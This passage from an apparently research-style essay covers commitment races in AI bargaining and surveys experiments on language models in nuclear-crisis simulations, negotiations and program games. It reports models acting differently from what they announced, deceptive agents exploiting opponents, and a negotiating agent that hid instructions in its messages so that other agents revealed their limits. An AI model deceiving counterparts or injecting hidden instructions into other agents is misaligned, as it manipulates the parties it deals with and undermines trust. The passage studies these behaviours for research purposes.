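These arguments concern systems that nobody has built, so they cannot establish how often early commitments would rule out better ones. They do weaken the case for relying on a later superintelligence to find a good fallback. It might find one easily if it started with no commitments, but it might inherit commitments from its predecessors.

### Who would refuse a cheaper clash?

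A safe Pareto improvement has to be an improvement by the agents' own standards. If a fallback gives each side 2 units, an agent that counts every unit the other gets as a loss of *s* units gains 2 − 2*s*. It accepts unless *s* is at least 1, so moderately spiteful agents would still agree. They would reject an uneven fallback at lower levels of spite. If it gave them 1 unit and the other side 3, they would refuse whenever *s* was above one-third.

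Clifton's unforgiving agent wants to punish its counterpart, so it would refuse a fallback that ends the punishment. Someone who holds a territory sacred might reject a simulated war over it for the same reason they would reject a lottery. An agent that needs 6 and sees no value in anything less has no reason to accept or refuse a fallback of 2.

Whether a dogmatist can accept the fallback depends on the wording of its rule. An agent that must never accept less than 7 has to turn it down, but an agent that must always demand 7 can take it if its rule allows it to accept something else once the demand has failed. Two agents of the second kind would get 2 each instead of nothing. The fallback also wouldn't make them greedier, because their demands never change.

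Kokotajlo's consequentialists have the opposite problem. They would welcome a less damaging clash, but the scheme helps them only if they keep bargaining as though a clash were as damaging as before. An agent that weighs only consequences has no reason to do that unless something binds it. In the base example, two such agents that adopt the fallback of 2 and then adjust their demands get 3.67 each instead of 4.2. If they can foresee this and cannot bind themselves, they do better to reject the scheme.

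## How do present AI systems behave when they can threaten and commit?

Each agent in the theory follows one rule perfectly, whether that rule is to maximise, refuse or insist. Present AI systems are harder to classify. Researchers have placed language models in simulated crises, negotiations and games in which the players read each other's code. Some of the results are relevant to commitment races, although the researchers had other aims. Differences between systems in these tests may come from the prompt, the assigned role, the underlying model or the rules of the game rather than from the systems' values.

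### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then privately chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

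Threats usually did not make the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts, demonstrations and strikes. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them, and after 18% of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. Eight of the available options were concessions, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

These models appear not to behave like Kokotajlo's consequentialist, which gives way to a threat it believes, but the rules of the games may explain the difference. Announcements were not binding, so a model could reasonably hope that a threat was a bluff. In some scenarios, backing down also risked driving away a leader's allies. And every game ended with a winner and a loser, whereas an agent that gives way in the base example still gets 3 of the 10 units. A model that never concedes in these games might concede readily in a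 bargain where it gains something by doing so.

Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time overall. It wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." However, the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so the role may explain part of this behavior.

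GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight that had one. In the open-ended games, it announced restraint and its opponents believed it, so they escalated freely. This fits the argument that an agent known to give way attracts demands. With a deadline, its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident raised a lesser choice to the maximum.

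Payne suggests that training on human approval gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could override. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other scenario details. Whatever the cause, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it responds to pressure.

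Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it, which is close to Clifton's warning about credible threats. Two copies of Claude, each highly credible to the other, were using nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game was over by turn 7. But two equally credible copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so this is weak evidence about the effect of credibility.

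### Negotiators with different instructions

For the largest negotiation experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then bargained with one another about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between models cannot explain the results. Another language model scored each prompt for warmth and dominance.

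Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement significantly more often but got less from each deal. Agents with more dominant prompts got more from each deal, with no significant effect on how often they agreed. The entry with the best overall results reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. For example, if an agent with that agreement rate got 5 out of 10 from each deal, it would average 4.05 per negotiation. A tougher agent that got 6 from each deal would do better only if it reached agreement more than about 68% of the time.

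These agents could walk away, but they could not bind themselves to a demand. A failed negotiation might therefore reflect stubbornness, confusion or a sensible refusal. Warmth also describes how an agent behaves, and an agent that wants everything can still be friendly. Since the entrants wrote their own prompts, the warm agents may have differed from the cold ones in other ways that helped them.

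The entry that claimed the most value hid instructions in its messages, which led other agents to reveal what they would accept. It then pressed them for better terms. It ranked in the bottom 4% of agents on its counterparts' ratings of the experience. An opponent that learns an agent's limit knows exactly how much to demand. If B would settle for 3, for example, the opponent can demand 7. Present agents may therefore be easy to exploit for reasons unrelated to their values.

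### Agents that read each other's code

Program games let agents make real but short-lived commitments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether language models understand the programs that play such games. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names didn't hint at their behavior. Models did worse on programs that acted partly at random.

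A similar error rate in the base example would not deter an open commitment. Suppose A openly commits to 7, and 12% of the time B misreads A's program and commits as well, so they clash. A still expects about 6.2, more than the 5 it would get if both waited.

In the main experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of a game, saw the results and the other side's code, and then rewrote their own programs. There were ten runs of ten such cycles each. All the agents were told to maximise their payoff. The cooperative ones were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and the deceptive ones to mislead opponents where that would help. Using different instructions comes close to varying values while keeping the model fixed, although an instruction may not change what a model values.

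The instructions changed the programs. According to a language model that classified them, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and rarely tried to exploit anyone, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation. Even so, deceptive agents did not substantially outscore the agents they played, and every kind of agent did best against cooperative opponents. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first cycle, and after that they relied more on how the opponent had behaved.

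Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which agents would spread if successful ones left more copies. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins at the other's expense, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over from every starting mix. Because the same instructions fared so differently in the two games, neither result is a good guide to how they would fare in a third.

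The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a poor model of a commitment race, because nobody gains by committing to defect first. In their version, a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so learning that the other side has committed to defect is a reason to defect too. In the base example, by contrast, learning that the other side has demanded 7 is a reason to give way. The agents also could not choose when to commit.

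### Commitments that need everyone's consent

The rules for committing can matter more than whether agents care about each other. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, self-interested agents each propose their own next action, see all the proposals and decide whether to accept. The proposals bind only if everyone accepts. In ten training runs on the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose and accept cooperation, while agents without the commitment stage ended up defecting. When a partner proposed to defect, the trained agents rejected the proposals and defected themselves.

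In another game, a player could gain 2 in any round by making the other lose 1, but if both tried this, both got nothing. Once agents could bind themselves for several rounds, they learned to take turns, which earned each an average of 0.5 per round. In groups of up to ten agents that could contribute to a common pool, agents accepted the joint plan more than 99% of the time, though their training penalised proposals that left anyone worse off.

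A consent rule would also prevent the race in the base example. If A's demand for 7 became binding only with B's agreement, B would refuse, and the two would negotiate and get 5 each. The experiment is good evidence that self-interested agents can learn to use binding promises, but the agents had no way to make binding threats.

### Training agents to have moral values

Other researchers have tried to change a model's values through training. According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues (2024) trained language models in game-theoretic settings with several rewards, some utilitarian and some based on moral rules. The trained behaviour carried over to similar games, but *MoralReason* argues that these were too close to the training games to show that the behaviour would carry over more widely.

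These two kinds of reward would have different effects in the base example. An agent that maximises the two sides' combined payoff gets 10 from any outcome except a clash, so it would wait if there were any chance of the other side committing. It would never race, but it would yield to every demand. A rule against making threats would also keep an agent out of races, but would not determine whether it gives in to threats from others.

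*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a partly Kantian agent, which gives some weight to its own expected payoff and the rest to a moral payoff, defined as what it would get if both sides acted as it does. In the base example, both agents would get nothing if both committed. With a weight of 10% on the moral payoff, each agent would commit 29% of the time and they would clash 8% of the time, about half the rate for agents that maximise only their own payoff. With a weight of 2/7 or more, they would never commit. But such an agent would still accept 3 from an opponent that had already committed, because refusing is worse by both measures.

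AI systems may also behave less morally under pressure. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated games with strong moral contexts, and none consistently acted morally when doing so conflicted with its incentives. GPT-4o-mini scored highest for morality, while Qwen-3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest. The models often behaved immorally in the Prisoner's Dilemma and when their opponents did questionable things. A model like this could pass every test against fair partners and still enter a commitment race with an opponent that threatens it.

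### Responding to harmless threats

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal, which draws threats towards something harmless. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money instead. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both equally often.

Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than either fine-tuning a model or breaking the task into three steps. The fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to respond to the harmless threats as it did to ordinary ones. In the three-step method, the model first detects a harmless threat, then rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The two methods matched responses to harmless threats with responses to ordinary ones about equally well, but the three-step method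 had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour.

The three-step method hides the original threat from the part of the system that decides how to respond. A model that knew the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in, since refusing would not harm its user. But no agent in the experiment had to choose which threat to make, so it remains unclear whether a threatener would switch to burning money.

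The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse hasty commitments, for example by recommending irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or by failing to seek relevant information when they have time. The tests would begin with conversations and could later use more realistic settings, including Payne's crisis simulation. In April 2026, the Center had only a preliminary example and an informal impression that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. It thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much they would reveal about future systems.

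### An experiment on values and timing

The main experiments differ in whether an agent can bind itself and in what the researchers varied.

| Study | Can one agent bind itself? | Can it choose when? | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | No | No | Model and scenario |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | No | No | Prompt and type of deal |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes, through its program | No | Instructions and game |
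| *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* | Only if all agree | At each step | Learning method and game |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | No | No | Way of adding a surrogate goal |

None of these studies both lets an agent choose when to commit to a demand and varies what the agent values. An experiment that did both could use the base example. Two agents would have ten steps to divide 10 units. At each step, an agent could wait, study the other agent or commit to demanding 7. The other agent would learn of a commitment one step later, so both could commit before either knew what the other had done. If neither committed by the end, each would get 5.

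The researchers would train copies of one model to have different preferences. One copy would value every unit equally, another would value each further unit less, a third would be satisfied with 3 units, and a fourth would refuse any deal it considered extortion. They would first have to check these preferences on unrelated choices, since Dhoot and colleagues found that training for risk aversion can carry over unevenly to new question formats. Every copy would get the same prompts and play both roles. Repeating the experiment with a different model would show whether the results depended on the first one.

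Two variations would help explain any differences. In one, commitments would bind only with the other side's consent, which removes the advantage of going first. Agents that still hurried would probably be reacting to the wording or following a habit. In the other, an agent would learn at the start that its opponent had already committed to 7. This would test whether the agent gives in to demands, independently of whether it makes them.

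The experiment would need only about 100 bargains for each kind of agent. In the earlier calculations for agents that commit without seeing each other's choices, risk-neutral agents clashed 16% of the time and square-root agents 4%. That many bargains would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. But copies of one trained agent tend to act alike, so researchers would need several separately trained agents of each kind. They would also have to record when agents committed, because agents can clash without racing.
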